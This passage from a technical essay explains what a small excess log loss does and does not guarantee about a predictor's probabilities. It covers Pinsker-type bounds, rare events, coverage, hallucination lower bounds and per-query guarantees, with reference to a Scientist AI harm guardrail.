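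The last column uses a refined Pinsker inequality from Seldin's textbook, which puts q between p − √(2pε) and p + √(2pε) + 2ε. The range narrows for rare events because p appears under the root. The refinement helps most when ε is much smaller than p. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, the exact range is 0.0087 to 0.0115, the refined range is 0.0086 to 0.0116, and Pinsker's is 0.003 to 0.017. At p = 0.5 the refined range is wider than Pinsker's, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the narrower one.

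In this regime, an excess loss of ε allows a probability p to change by roughly √(2p(1 − p)ε) in either direction. An excess of 0.0001 nats allows a change of about 0.7 percentage points when the probability is 50 percent, and about 0.14 points when it is 1 percent. The relative change is larger for the rare event, at about 14 percent of its original probability compared with 1.4 percent.

Users usually face the opposite problem, because they see the predictor's answer q and want to know the target p. This requires inverting the other argument. If the predictor answers 0.01 with an excess of at most 0.01 nats, the target could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.027. Pinsker's limit is 0.081. A refinement by Ordentlich and Weinberger replaces ε/2 under the root with ε/φ(q), where

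φ(q) = ln((1 − q)/q)/(1 − 2q).

This refinement gives an upper limit of 0.056. Gerchinovitz and colleagues found a short proof of it and showed that φ(q) is the largest multiplier that works for every p. They prefer such formulas in proofs because the exact inverse is "unreadable", but a developer can compute the exact inverse numerically and doesn't need the approximation.

### Small changes can cost unlimited loss

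All these inequalities show that a small excess loss guarantees a small change in probabilities, but the converse is false. Suppose an event has a target probability of 0.001. A predictor that gives it a probability of one in a million has an excess loss of 0.006 nats. With a probability of 10^(−100) the excess loss is 0.22 nats, and with a probability of zero it is infinite. In all three cases, no probability has changed by more than 0.001.

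A large excess loss is weak evidence of different behavior. A language model that assigns essentially zero probability to one rare spelling mistake could have an enormous loss and still behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor in ordinary use.

Conversely, a small total variation distance (TV) between the predictor's distribution and the true one guarantees a small excess loss, provided the predictor gives no outcome too small a probability. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, proved that the excess loss is at most ln(1 + 2·TV²/Q_min), where Q_min is the smallest probability that the predictor gives to any outcome. If Q_min and TV are both 0.001, the excess is at most 0.002 nats. The bound is of little use for a language model choosing among 50,000 tokens, because Q_min is at most 1/50,000 and usually far smaller.

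Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, identifies where the converse breaks down. His result compares the KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√P − √Q)² and is never more than twice the total variation distance. Together these facts give

KL(P‖Q) ≤ 6·TV + Σ P(y)·ln(P(y)/Q(y)), summed only over outcomes with P(y) > 4·Q(y).

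So if the probabilities barely change, a large excess can come only from outcomes that the predictor underrates more than fourfold. (The threshold of four is arbitrary, and any number above one works with different constants.)

### Additive and multiplicative guarantees

A bound on total variation distance is additive, so it limits the error in every probability to the same number of percentage points. This is useful for an event with a probability of 30 percent. With an excess loss of 0.0001 nats, Pinsker's limit is 0.007, which keeps the model's probability for that event between 29.3 and 30.7 percent.

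For an event with a probability of one in a million, the same guarantee allows any answer from zero to 0.7 percent, about 7,000 times the target. Exact inversion lowers the top of the range to about one in 9,500, which is more than 100 times the target, and leaves the bottom at practically zero. A seemingly negligible excess therefore gives developers almost no information about the model's accuracy on the rarest events, which include many catastrophic harms.

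A multiplicative guarantee would limit the ratio between the two probabilities instead. Sason and Verdú define the Rényi divergence of order infinity as the logarithm of the largest ratio P(y)/Q(y) over all outcomes. If that ratio is at most 2, every event's target probability is at most twice the predictor's answer, however rare the event. For example, if the predictor gives a harm a probability of one in a million, the target probability is at most two in a million. A separate limit on Q(y)/P(y) would rule out large overestimates.

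The Scientist AI guardrail needs this kind of accuracy because it compares log-odds. Adding an error of 0.007 to a probability of one in a million changes the log-odds by almost 9. If both ratios are at most 2, the error in any event's log-odds is at most 1.39.

A ratio bound is less useful for common events. A predictor that assigns a probability of 0.3 when the target is 0.6 satisfies a bound of 2 in both directions, although it is off by 30 percentage points. Developers would therefore want a bound on the absolute difference as well.

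A small excess log loss does not bound the ratio P/Q between the target's probability and the predictor's, because it limits the average of ln(P/Q) under the target, not the maximum. A bound on the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q does limit how far the target can exceed the predictor in relative terms, but the limit is only useful for events that are common enough. If the predictor gives an event probability q, the target probability is at most 1 + TV/q times q. With a TV of 0.007, that factor is 1.07 at q = 0.1 but about 7,000 at q = one in a million.

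A bound can also combine a multiplicative factor with an additive remainder. Sason uses the E_γ divergence, which is the largest value of P(A) − γ·Q(A) over all events A. P(A) is therefore at most γ·Q(A) plus this divergence. When γ = 1, the divergence is the total variation distance.

We can use the binary divergence to limit the remainder for γ = 10. Collect all the outcomes that the predictor underrates more than tenfold, and let p be their combined target probability. The predictor gives them less than p/10, which costs at least kl(p‖p/10), and this is at least 1.40·p. Their combined probability is therefore at most ε/1.40, or about 0.00007 for an excess of 0.0001 nats. Every event then satisfies

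P(A) ≤ 10·Q(A) + 0.00007.

The remainder is about 100 times smaller than Pinsker's limit but still 70 times larger than one in a million. Reducing it to one in a million would require an excess loss of about 0.0000014 nats on that query.

### Other losses

Like log loss, the Brier score has a unique optimum at the true probabilities. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Its average exceeds the best possible average by the sum of (P(y) − Q(y))² over all outcomes y.

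For a yes-or-no question with target probability p and answer q, the excess Brier score is exactly 2(p − q)². By Pinsker's inequality, the excess log loss is never smaller than this. An excess Brier score of 0.01 lets the answer differ from any target by up to 0.07, so the answer for an event with a probability of 1 percent could be anywhere from zero to 8.1 percent. The same excess in log loss restricts the answer to between 0.16 and 3.1 percent. Answering zero adds only 0.0002 to the Brier score but makes the log loss infinite.

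The difference grows with the number of possible outcomes. In February 2026, Beretta, Cesari and Colomboni, in *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies*, found the best possible constant for a whole family of losses. A parameter α selects the loss, with α = 1 for log loss and α = 2 for half the Brier score. When the forecast is close to the target, the excess is approximately

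½·Σ (P(y) − Q(y))²·P(y)^(α − 2).

Log loss divides each squared error by the outcome's probability, so a given error adds more loss on a rare outcome. The Brier score weights all outcomes equally. When α is 3, each squared error is multiplied by the outcome's probability, so errors on rare outcomes add very little loss.

For log loss, the limit of √(ε/2) does not depend on K, the number of outcomes. The limit is also independent of K for every α below 1. For the Brier score, if the excess score is b, the limit is ½√(K·b) when K is even and slightly tighter when K is odd.

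Suppose the target gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens. A predictor halves the probability of 25,000 of them and raises the rest by half, so its total variation distance from the target is 0.25. Its excess log loss is 0.144 nats, which is easy to notice. Its excess Brier score is only 0.000005, because the Brier score squares the error on each token and those errors are already tiny.

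Beretta and colleagues proved that no positive constant works when α is above 2 and there are at least three outcomes. A predictor can then shift probability between two rare outcomes with an excess loss that becomes negligible even compared with the square of the shift. With only two outcomes, a bound still holds because they cannot both be rare.

Bengio and colleagues could base their training objective J on any loss in this family, since each has its only minimum at the true probabilities. But the same small value of J would restrict behavior much more under some losses than under others. Their Predictor answers yes-or-no questions, so it would avoid the Brier score's weakness with many outcomes. The choice of loss would still matter for probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, a predictor that gives a catastrophe zero probability when the true risk is 1 percent has an excess Brier score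 of only 0.0002.

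## Which errors does log loss punish, and which does it barely notice?

Very different mistakes can produce the same excess loss on one query. For a yes-or-no question with target probability p and answer q, the excess is the binary divergence kl(p‖q). Swapping p and q can change its value, so underrating a likely event and overrating an unlikely one can produce different excess losses, even with the same two probabilities.

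### Underrating and overrating an event

Suppose an action has a 1 percent chance of causing harm and the predictor answers 0.01 percent. The excess loss is

0.01·ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99·ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.0461 − 0.0099 = 0.036 nats.

Suppose a harm follows 1 in 100 queries of some kind, and a predictor puts its probability at 1 in 10,000, which is wrong by a factor of 100. When the harm occurs, the wrong answer has a loss 4.6 nats higher than the right one. In the other 99 cases, its loss is 0.01 nats lower. The average excess is about 0.036 nats, about a seventh of the average excess per token that the 2022 scaling law implies for Chinchilla. In a test with 100 such queries, there is a 37 percent chance that no harm occurs, and the wrong predictor then has the lower loss.

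Lowering the model's probability for the outcome further adds little to the expected loss. Each additional factor of 100 adds about 0.046 nats, so the probability would have to fall to about 10^(−46) for the excess to reach one nat. The expected loss is infinite only if the probability is exactly zero, and even then a test may not reveal the problem. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) point out in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* that a model's expected log loss can be unbounded while its measured loss on a sample is very probably about the same as the true distribution's. The infinite term appears only if the sample contains the outcome that the model ruled out.

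Now take an event with a true chance of one in a billion and a predictor that answers 50 percent. The excess loss is

10^(−9)·ln(10^(−9)/0.5) + (1 − 10^(−9))·ln((1 − 10^(−9))/0.5) ≈ −0.00000002 + 0.693 = 0.69 nats.

The answer is too high by a factor of 500 million. If instead the event had a 50 percent chance and the predictor answered one in a billion, the excess loss would be 0.5·ln(0.5/10^(−9)) + 0.5·ln(0.5/(1 − 10^(−9))) = 10.02 − 0.35 = 9.67 nats.

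| Target | Answer | Excess loss (nats) | Divergence in the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | infinite | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| One in a billion | 50% | 0.69 | 9.7 |

Excess loss is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from the target distribution P, where Q is the predictor's distribution, so each outcome counts in proportion to its target probability. If the predictor gives half its probability to a one-in-a-billion event, that event contributes almost nothing to the average. But the predictor has also halved the probability of everything else, which adds about ln 2 to the loss.

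Log loss depends only on the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred, a property called locality. A predictor that moved half its probability to one absurd event would therefore have the same loss as one that spread that half over a million absurd events. According to *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018), log loss is the only local loss that the true probabilities minimize.

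For a rare event, log loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates when the errors are equal in percentage points, but less when they are equal in ratio. If the true probability is 1 percent, an estimate of 0.1 percent adds 0.014 nats to the expected loss, while an estimate of 1.9 percent, which is off by the same 0.9 points, adds only 0.003. An estimate of 10 percent, which is too high by a factor of ten, adds 0.071 nats, five times as much as the estimate of 0.1 percent, which is too low by the same factor. The Scientist AI guardrail works with log-odds, where ratios matter, so in its terms log loss penalizes underestimates of a rare harm less than overestimates.

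An objective could use the other direction, KL(Q‖P), which weights each outcome by the predictor's own probability. The variational objective F, described earlier as a computable substitute for J, uses this direction for theories. Any probability on an impossible outcome makes KL(Q‖P) infinite, but omitting a possible outcome adds little. The learner that never considered the biased coin was only 1.92 nats above the floor of F, whereas KL(P‖Q) between the same two distributions over theories is infinite. For text, KL(Q‖P) is impractical because it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes, while log loss requires only samples of real text.

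### Invalid outputs at low loss

Language models generate text by sampling from their own probabilities, so a model that gives nonsense any probability will eventually produce some. Suppose real answers are always valid, such as programs that compile. If a model gives invalid answers a total probability of δ and scales the valid ones down in proportion, its excess loss per whole answer is −ln(1 − δ). The excess loss is therefore 0.030 nats per answer if 3 percent of the model's answers are invalid, and 0.051 nats if 5 percent are.

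If a share δ of a model's answers are invalid, its excess loss ε is at least kl(0‖δ) = −ln(1 − δ), because the excess on the full set of answers is never below the binary divergence. The share of invalid answers is therefore at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is slightly less than ε. This bound is much tighter than the one from Pinsker's inequality. To keep invalid answers below 1 percent, Pinsker's inequality requires an excess of at most 0.0002 nats, while the exact formula allows 0.010.

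Rittler and Chaudhuri found a similar reduction in the amount of training data needed. They assume that every training example is valid and that the true distribution is one of a finite set of candidate models. They proved that twice as many examples are enough to halve the tolerated share of invalid outputs, whereas one would expect to need four times as many based on total variation distance. Fewer are needed because a model with invalid outputs assigns probability to outputs that the true distribution never produces. They also proved that no method that picks from the candidates can do better in general.

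When no candidate model matches the true distribution, minimizing log loss can favor an invalid model over a valid one. Suppose one model writes nonsense 10 percent of the time but otherwise has the right proportions, and another never writes nonsense but gives zero probability to one real answer in a thousand. The first model's excess loss is 0.105 nats, and the second's is infinite. In 2018, Hanneke and colleagues studied how hard it is to find a valid model with low loss in this situation. They showed that if the learner must choose one of the candidates, the number of outputs someone must check for validity grows exponentially in the worst case as the tolerated loss shrinks.

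Rittler and Chaudhuri's algorithm shows how log loss rewards putting a little probability on invalid outputs. To guarantee a low log loss, it blends the best-fitting model with a uniform distribution over all possible outputs, so that no real output has a probability of zero. They give the uniform distribution a small weight, an eighth of the tolerated error.

### Falsehoods about facts seen once

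A model can produce false outputs with no excess loss. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data. Without other evidence, the best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365. A model that samples a date from these probabilities will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this observation into a lower bound on how often language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. The bound applies to arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. It relies on I. J. Good and Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is approximately the share of observations that occur exactly once in the sample. If half of the lunch facts in the training data appear only once, about half of the lunch facts in future text will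 be new. A calibrated model must therefore assign roughly that much probability to lunch statements absent from its training data, almost all of which are false.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They expect a base model, one trained only to predict text, to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts if 20 percent of those facts appear exactly once in the training data.

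Their general argument turns the language model into a classifier. Take a collection of statements, half of them real and half random errors, and accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

generation error rate ≥ 2·(classifier error rate) − V/E − m,

where V is the number of valid statements and m measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probabilities that the model and real text give to the accepted statements.

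The classifier can go wrong by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements. Each error it accepts has a model probability above 1/E, so the share of errors it accepts is at most the total probability the model puts on those errors. If it rejects many valid statements, real text often falls below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put a similar amount of probability there. Valid statements below the threshold have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest is on errors. Adding the bounds for the two cases gives the inequality. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. No classifier can identify the right date for someone who never appears in the data.

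Training on log loss keeps m small. Suppose the accepted statements make up 70 percent of real text but the model gives them a total probability of 60 percent. Scaling their probabilities up to a total of 70 percent would reduce the loss by kl(0.7‖0.6) = 0.0216 nats, the same amount as for the coin. Kalai and colleagues show that m is the slope of the loss under this kind of rescaling, so m is zero at any local minimum, provided the network can represent the rescaled probabilities.

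The bound has limits. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that appear many times or that follow rules, as arithmetic does. A model can also avoid falsehoods by answering "I don't know", but it is then miscalibrated as a predictor of text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (May 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues again trace the initial pressure to hallucinate to next-word prediction. They argue that tests that reward guessing help hallucinations persist.

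A Scientist AI Predictor that reports 1/365 for each date makes no error, because its output is the probability itself. The problem would return if someone sampled statements from it and presented them as facts.

### Rare sequences in trained models

Researchers need to know sentences' true probabilities to find out how trained models treat the tail of language, the huge number of sentences that are each very rare. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a mid-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, so they could compute the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and tested them on 500,000 others.

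The new models gave most test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Any model with a positive excess loss underrates real sentences on average, so the dependence on rarity is more informative than the shortfall itself. Rare sentences also tend to be longer, and errors on individual tokens add up, but LeBrun and colleagues found that the error grew faster with length than this accumulation alone would explain.

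More data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. A mid-sized GPT-2 model trained on 30 million fresh sentences had a loss roughly 0.16 nats per token lower than one trained on a million, but the underestimation eventually stopped shrinking for most of the distribution.

The missing probability had gone to garbled text. LeBrun and colleagues repeatedly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in the test sentences to make 15 million altered versions. The model gave too much probability to the heavily altered versions but not to common sentences. This fits the asymmetry of log loss. Garbled sentences almost never occur in the training data, so probability placed on them raises the loss only to the extent that it lowers the probability of real sentences. The models were small by current standards, and LeBrun and colleagues caution that their artificial language was probably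 less structured than a natural one, which they expected to make the task easier.

A later experiment with known probabilities shows how much a small part of the data can contribute to the divergence. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to write out paths through graphs. In 94 percent of the examples, only one path was possible. In another 5 percent, the correct path followed a rule too difficult for the networks to learn from the available data. As the paths lengthened from 8 to 24 intermediate steps, the KL divergence per answer grew in proportion, largely because of the difficult cases, but the share of answers to which the networks gave far too little probability stayed about the same.

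### The coverage principle

Chen and colleagues call that share the coverage profile. For a chosen factor N, it is the probability that an answer y drawn from the real distribution is one the model underrates at least N-fold:

Cov_N = Pr[ P(y)/Q(y) ≥ N ].

Smaller values are better. Excess loss is the average of ln(P/Q), while the coverage profile records how often ln(P/Q) reaches ln N.

Coverage matters after the initial training, when developers often let a model attempt a problem many times and use an automatic check to find the successful attempts. They can keep the best attempt, or use reinforcement learning to make successful ones more likely. If the model gives correct solutions a probability of 1 percent, a hundred attempts will include at least one success 63 percent of the time. At 0.01 percent, this happens only 1 percent of the time, so there is usually no success to reinforce.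 Yet, as in the harm example, lowering the probability from 1 percent to 0.01 percent can raise the loss by as little as 0.036 nats.

A small excess loss does guarantee good coverage, because

Cov_N ≤ KL(P‖Q)/(ln N − 1 + 1/N).

At N = 10 the denominator is 1.40, which gives the earlier limit on outcomes whose probability is underestimated more than tenfold. The bound can be almost exact. For the predictor that lowers a 1 percent probability to 0.01 percent, the bound at N = 100 is 1.001 percent, and the true value is 1 percent.

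A large excess loss, however, does not imply poor coverage. Suppose a coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses and a model learns from 500 tosses. There is a 61 percent chance that none of the 500 are heads, and if the model copies the observed frequency, it will then give heads a probability of zero. Its excess loss is infinite, but it fails to cover only 0.1 percent of outcomes. Similarly, an excess loss totaling 20 nats over a long answer makes the bound useless at N = 100, because 20/3.6 is far above 1, but most answers may still be well covered.

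Chen and colleagues' central theorem explains why training often produces good coverage even when the excess loss is large. If a model gives a training example 1/N of the probability that the true distribution gives it, the model's loss on that example is ln N higher. A model that did this on many examples would fit the training data worse than the true distribution, so training that picks the best-fitting candidate would not choose it. The resulting limit on Cov_N does not explicitly depend on the length of the answers, and part of it shrinks as N grows. Chen and colleagues call this the coverage principle. The theorem assumes that the true distribution is among the candidates and that training finds the best fit.

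Lower loss can also come with worse coverage. In another of their experiments, 90 percent of the graphs followed one rule for choosing a path and 10 percent followed the opposite rule, and the network could not learn to tell the two groups apart. Simplify this to two possible answers:

| Probabilities given to the two answers | Average loss (nats) | Success in 1 attempt | Success in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
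| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 82% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% | 99.6% |

The uneven split has a much lower loss and is better for a single attempt, but it rarely produces the minority answer. The real network moved toward this split during training. Its divergence fell throughout, while its coverage improved at first and then worsened as it assigned less probability to the smaller group.

A later paper, *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether protecting coverage helps in practice. It changed supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, by stopping training on the examples whose loss had fallen the most since the stage began. This leaves more of the training for the other examples. On a small graph task, standard training had the lowest loss and the best single-attempt accuracy, but models trained with this filtering succeeded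 more often within eight attempts.

They then used the method on OLMo-3, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rose in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, by up to 16.8 percentage points. Single-attempt results were mixed. After reinforcement learning, the models trained this way had better single-attempt accuracy in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points, including the three coding comparisons where they had been behind before reinforcement learning.

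Robot control shows a similar pattern. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that, among training checkpoints with similar single-attempt success, success over many attempts better predicted performance after reinforcement learning. This measure did not rank all checkpoints correctly, because some much earlier ones overtook the others only after enough further training.

Cross-entropy, as average log loss is usually called in machine learning, is thus a good guide to later usefulness when the total excess loss over a whole answer is small, but a poor one when a few hopeless cases dominate the loss or when the model lowers its loss by putting very little probability on a minority of answers. Developers can't measure coverage directly on real text either, since it also depends on the unknown true probabilities, so they use success over many attempts as a proxy.

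A model can have good coverage and still produce many false outputs. If it puts half its probability on nonsense and halves the probability of every real answer, its Cov_N is still zero for every N above 2. That may be acceptable for programming, where tests can discard the failed attempts. But a guardrail that uses a predicted probability of harm has only a single number, with no attempts to filter. If the true probability is 1 percent, a predictor that gives 0.01 percent still covers the 99 percent of outcomes in which no harm occurs.

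## What does a small average say about a single query?

The excess loss ε is an average over the training distribution, but a user or a guardrail relies on one answer at a time. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance on query x is at most √(KL(x)/2), where KL(x) is the excess loss on that query. Averaging over the training distribution π gives

Σ π(x)·TV(x) ≤ Σ π(x)·√(KL(x)/2) ≤ √(ε/2).

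The second step holds because the square root is concave, so an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. With ε = 0.001 nats, the answers differ from the target by at most 2.2 percentage points on average.

Now take any class S of queries, and let π(S) be its share of the training distribution. No query has a negative excess, so the class cannot contribute more than the whole of ε. Therefore

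average excess loss on S ≤ ε/π(S).

If ε is 0.001 nats and the class makes up one query in a million, this cap is 1,000 nats per query. A predictor that completely reverses an answer, giving 1 percent when the target is 99 percent, has an excess of only 4.5 nats on that query. If it did this on the whole class, it would add 0.0000045 nats to the average, less than half a percent of ε.

| Share of training queries | Cap on their average excess (nats) | Largest average change in probability |
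|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.99998 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | practically 1 |

A predictor that is perfect outside the class reaches the cap, so lowering the cap requires further information. The cap still limits how many answers can be badly wrong. Changing a probability by t or more adds at least 2t² nats to the loss on that query, so the share of queries with such a change is at most ε/(2t²). With ε = 0.001, at most 5 percent of answers can be off by ten percentage points or more, and at most 0.2 percent by fifty points or more.

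Developers would need an ε of 0.00000002 nats to keep the average change on a one-in-a-million class below ten points by this route. The best estimates of the floor for web text leave the best model's excess uncertain by up to 0.074 nats per byte, millions of times more. Developers can also lower the cap by drawing rare classes more often in training, which raises π(S).

### Average loss and accumulated evidence

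The earlier error of answering 0.01 percent when the probability of harm is 1 percent adds 0.036 nats to the loss on each query. If a predictor makes this error only on a class containing one in a million queries, its average excess loss is 3.6 × 10^(−8) nats.

A loss curve would not show a difference that small. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), three training runs that differed only in their random seed ended at a perplexity of 16.33, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so this variation is about 0.002 nats, or roughly 50,000 times the effect of the error. A test on a million fresh queries would not help either, because it would include only about one query from the class. In 99 out of 100 such tests no harm would follow, so the wrong predictor would score at least as well as the right one.

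Out of 10^12 training queries, about a million come from the class. The error lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.036 nats on each of these, or about 36,000 nats in total. Random variation in how often the harm occurs would typically change this total by only about 460 nats. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each. Here that ratio is about e^36,000, or more than 10^15,000, so an exact Bayesian comparison would be virtually certain to reject the wrong predictor.

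The average and the total rank predictors in the same order, since the total is the average times 10^12. But a gap from the optimum that looks small as an average can look large as a total. A predictor with an average residual loss of 0.001 nats is a billion nats short of the optimum over the same data, nearly 30,000 times the loss from the error on the rare class. Training that stops there has not done anything like an exact Bayesian comparison, so we can't conclude that it has removed the error just because such a comparison would penalize it.

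If the class never occurs in training, the error adds nothing to the average or total training loss. An exact Bayesian could still disfavor it through the prior. Suppose the prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit in its description. A theory that needs 20 bits to state an exception then starts out about a million times less likely than the same theory without the exception. Data from other queries can't increase that ratio if the two theories agree on those queries, and the prior would penalize a shorter exception less.

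### What gradient training does with rare queries

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's adjustable numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the latest examples. A simple case shows how far this resembles accumulating evidence. Suppose one adjustable number sets the log-odds of harm for the rare class and affects nothing else. After each query from the class, gradient descent adds

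r·(h − q),

where r is the step size, h is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 otherwise, and q is the current answer. If the answer starts at 0.01 percent and the true probability is 1 percent, it reaches half the true value after about 460/r queries from the class. With r = 0.001, that takes 460,000 queries, and a run with a million of them almost fully corrects the error. With r = 0.0001, the answer is still below 0.03 percent after a million queries. A Bayesian choosing between the two answers would almost always have settled the question after a thousand.

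So gradient descent accumulates evidence, but at a speed that depends on the step size rather than on the strength of the evidence. In a real network, most of the adjustable numbers also affect many other queries. About a million of those arrive between one query from the class and the next, and their updates can undo the correction, or make it themselves if the class resembles more common queries. A network too small to get everything right will also tend to make errors where they add least to the average loss, so errors are more likely on rare classes.

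Experiments suggest that small language models predict rare items poorly. LeBrun and colleagues' models still underestimated the probability of rare sentences after training on 30 million examples. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the average KL divergence between the predictions of models that differed only in their random seed. They compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at various points in training.

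The models first became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps they became less alike, even though their losses kept falling. They then slowly grew more similar again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start. On infrequent tokens, the models disagreed more at the end of training than before training, though their initial agreement means little because untrained models all give nearly uniform predictions. Their predictions of frequent tokens were much more consistent. Fehlauer and colleagues tested only small models on about 4,700 tokens of English text, and the trend with size suggests that larger models may agree better.

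### Disagreement at nearly equal loss

Predictive multiplicity means that models with nearly equal overall performance give different answers to the same query. The first bound limits this disagreement on average. If two predictors each have an excess loss of ε, each is on average within √(ε/2) of the target, so they are on average within 2√(ε/2) of each other. This limit is 4.5 percentage points for ε = 0.001 and 45 points for ε = 0.1.

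*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) trained small language models with five random seeds. For one design, the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.01 for the loss on general web text, but 0.17 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. For a second design, the standard deviations were 0.01 and 0.08. Developers who looked only at the loss on web text would have thought models from different seeds were nearly interchangeable.

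Large disagreements seem to be the exception, however. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether language models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. It covered 34 grammatical phenomena and 96 training configurations, with three seeds per configuration. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and a tenth of the gaps were above 0.160. This fits a small average difference with a long tail, although each score is itself an average over many sentences.

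A single model can also be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that require the same skill. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right on all 16 tries at a family, four for each question.

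The size of this drop indicates how the errors are distributed. If a model with 97 percent accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 tries right only 61 percent of the time. If it instead always failed the same 3 percent of questions, scattered randomly across families, and never failed the others, it would succeed on 89 percent of families. The measured 86 percent is much closer to 89, so the best models' errors are mostly concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest to questions it got right only sometimes.

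It is hard to guess which questions those will be. Failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail the others in the same family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers. The researchers had selected questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. They also scored answers as right or wrong, so the results don't measure excess log loss. But the results show that a model can have a high average and still reliably fail a question that looks just like the others in its family.

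### Why guarantees for one query need assumptions

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies whether, for prediction intervals, a better statistical method could turn an average guarantee into one for each query. In its example, a doctor tells each patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by, say, 10 to 15 mmHg, and wants such statements to be right 95 percent of the time.

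Split conformal prediction achieves this on average over patients, whatever the distribution of outcomes. It fits a model to half the past records, measures the model's errors on the other half, and makes the intervals wide enough to have covered slightly more than 95 percent of those outcomes. But suppose 4 percent of the clinic's patients are under 25. The intervals could miss the outcome for all of them and contain it for 99 percent of the other patients, and the overall coverage rate would still be 95 percent.

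Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that without assumptions, no useful method can guarantee every individual an interval with a 95 percent chance of containing the true outcome. A method with that guarantee would need intervals of infinite expected length for almost every patient whose exact characteristics have no chance of recurring. The drug's effect might change abruptly at the new patient's exact combination of age, history and symptoms, and other people's records cannot rule that out.

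Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, that the intervals miss at most 5 percent of outcomes within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals that miss at most 0.5 percent of outcomes overall. They then miss at most 0.005/0.1 = 5 percent in any such group, by the same division as in ε/π(S). The paper's main theorem shows that, without assumptions, no method can do essentially better than this approach and its simple variants. To cover groups as small as a millionth of the population, the intervals could miss at most one outcome in 20 million overall, so they would usually be too wide to be informative.

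Useful guarantees are possible if developers restrict the groups, for example to a few age bands chosen in advance. The restriction can be measured by the VC dimension of the family of groups, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. With n records and groups that each have a share of at least δ, a modified conformal method works well if the VC dimension is far below δn/log²(n). If the VC dimension is about 2n + 2, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee is again no better than the crude approach.

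Developers of a Scientist AI could similarly check classes of queries they name in advance, such as questions about toxins, if they had enough examples with known answers. These checks would not cover a selective deviation on queries that nobody thought to list.

Checking probabilities is harder still, because most queries have only one recorded outcome. Suppose a million different questions have one recorded answer each, and half the answers are yes and half are no. Each answer might be a fair coin toss, or each question might have a fixed answer that the predictor cannot foresee. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats either way, but its excess loss is zero in the first case and 0.693 nats in the second. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) found a similar limit for medians. Without making assumptions, nobody can estimate the median for a new case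 more accurately than they can predict its outcome.

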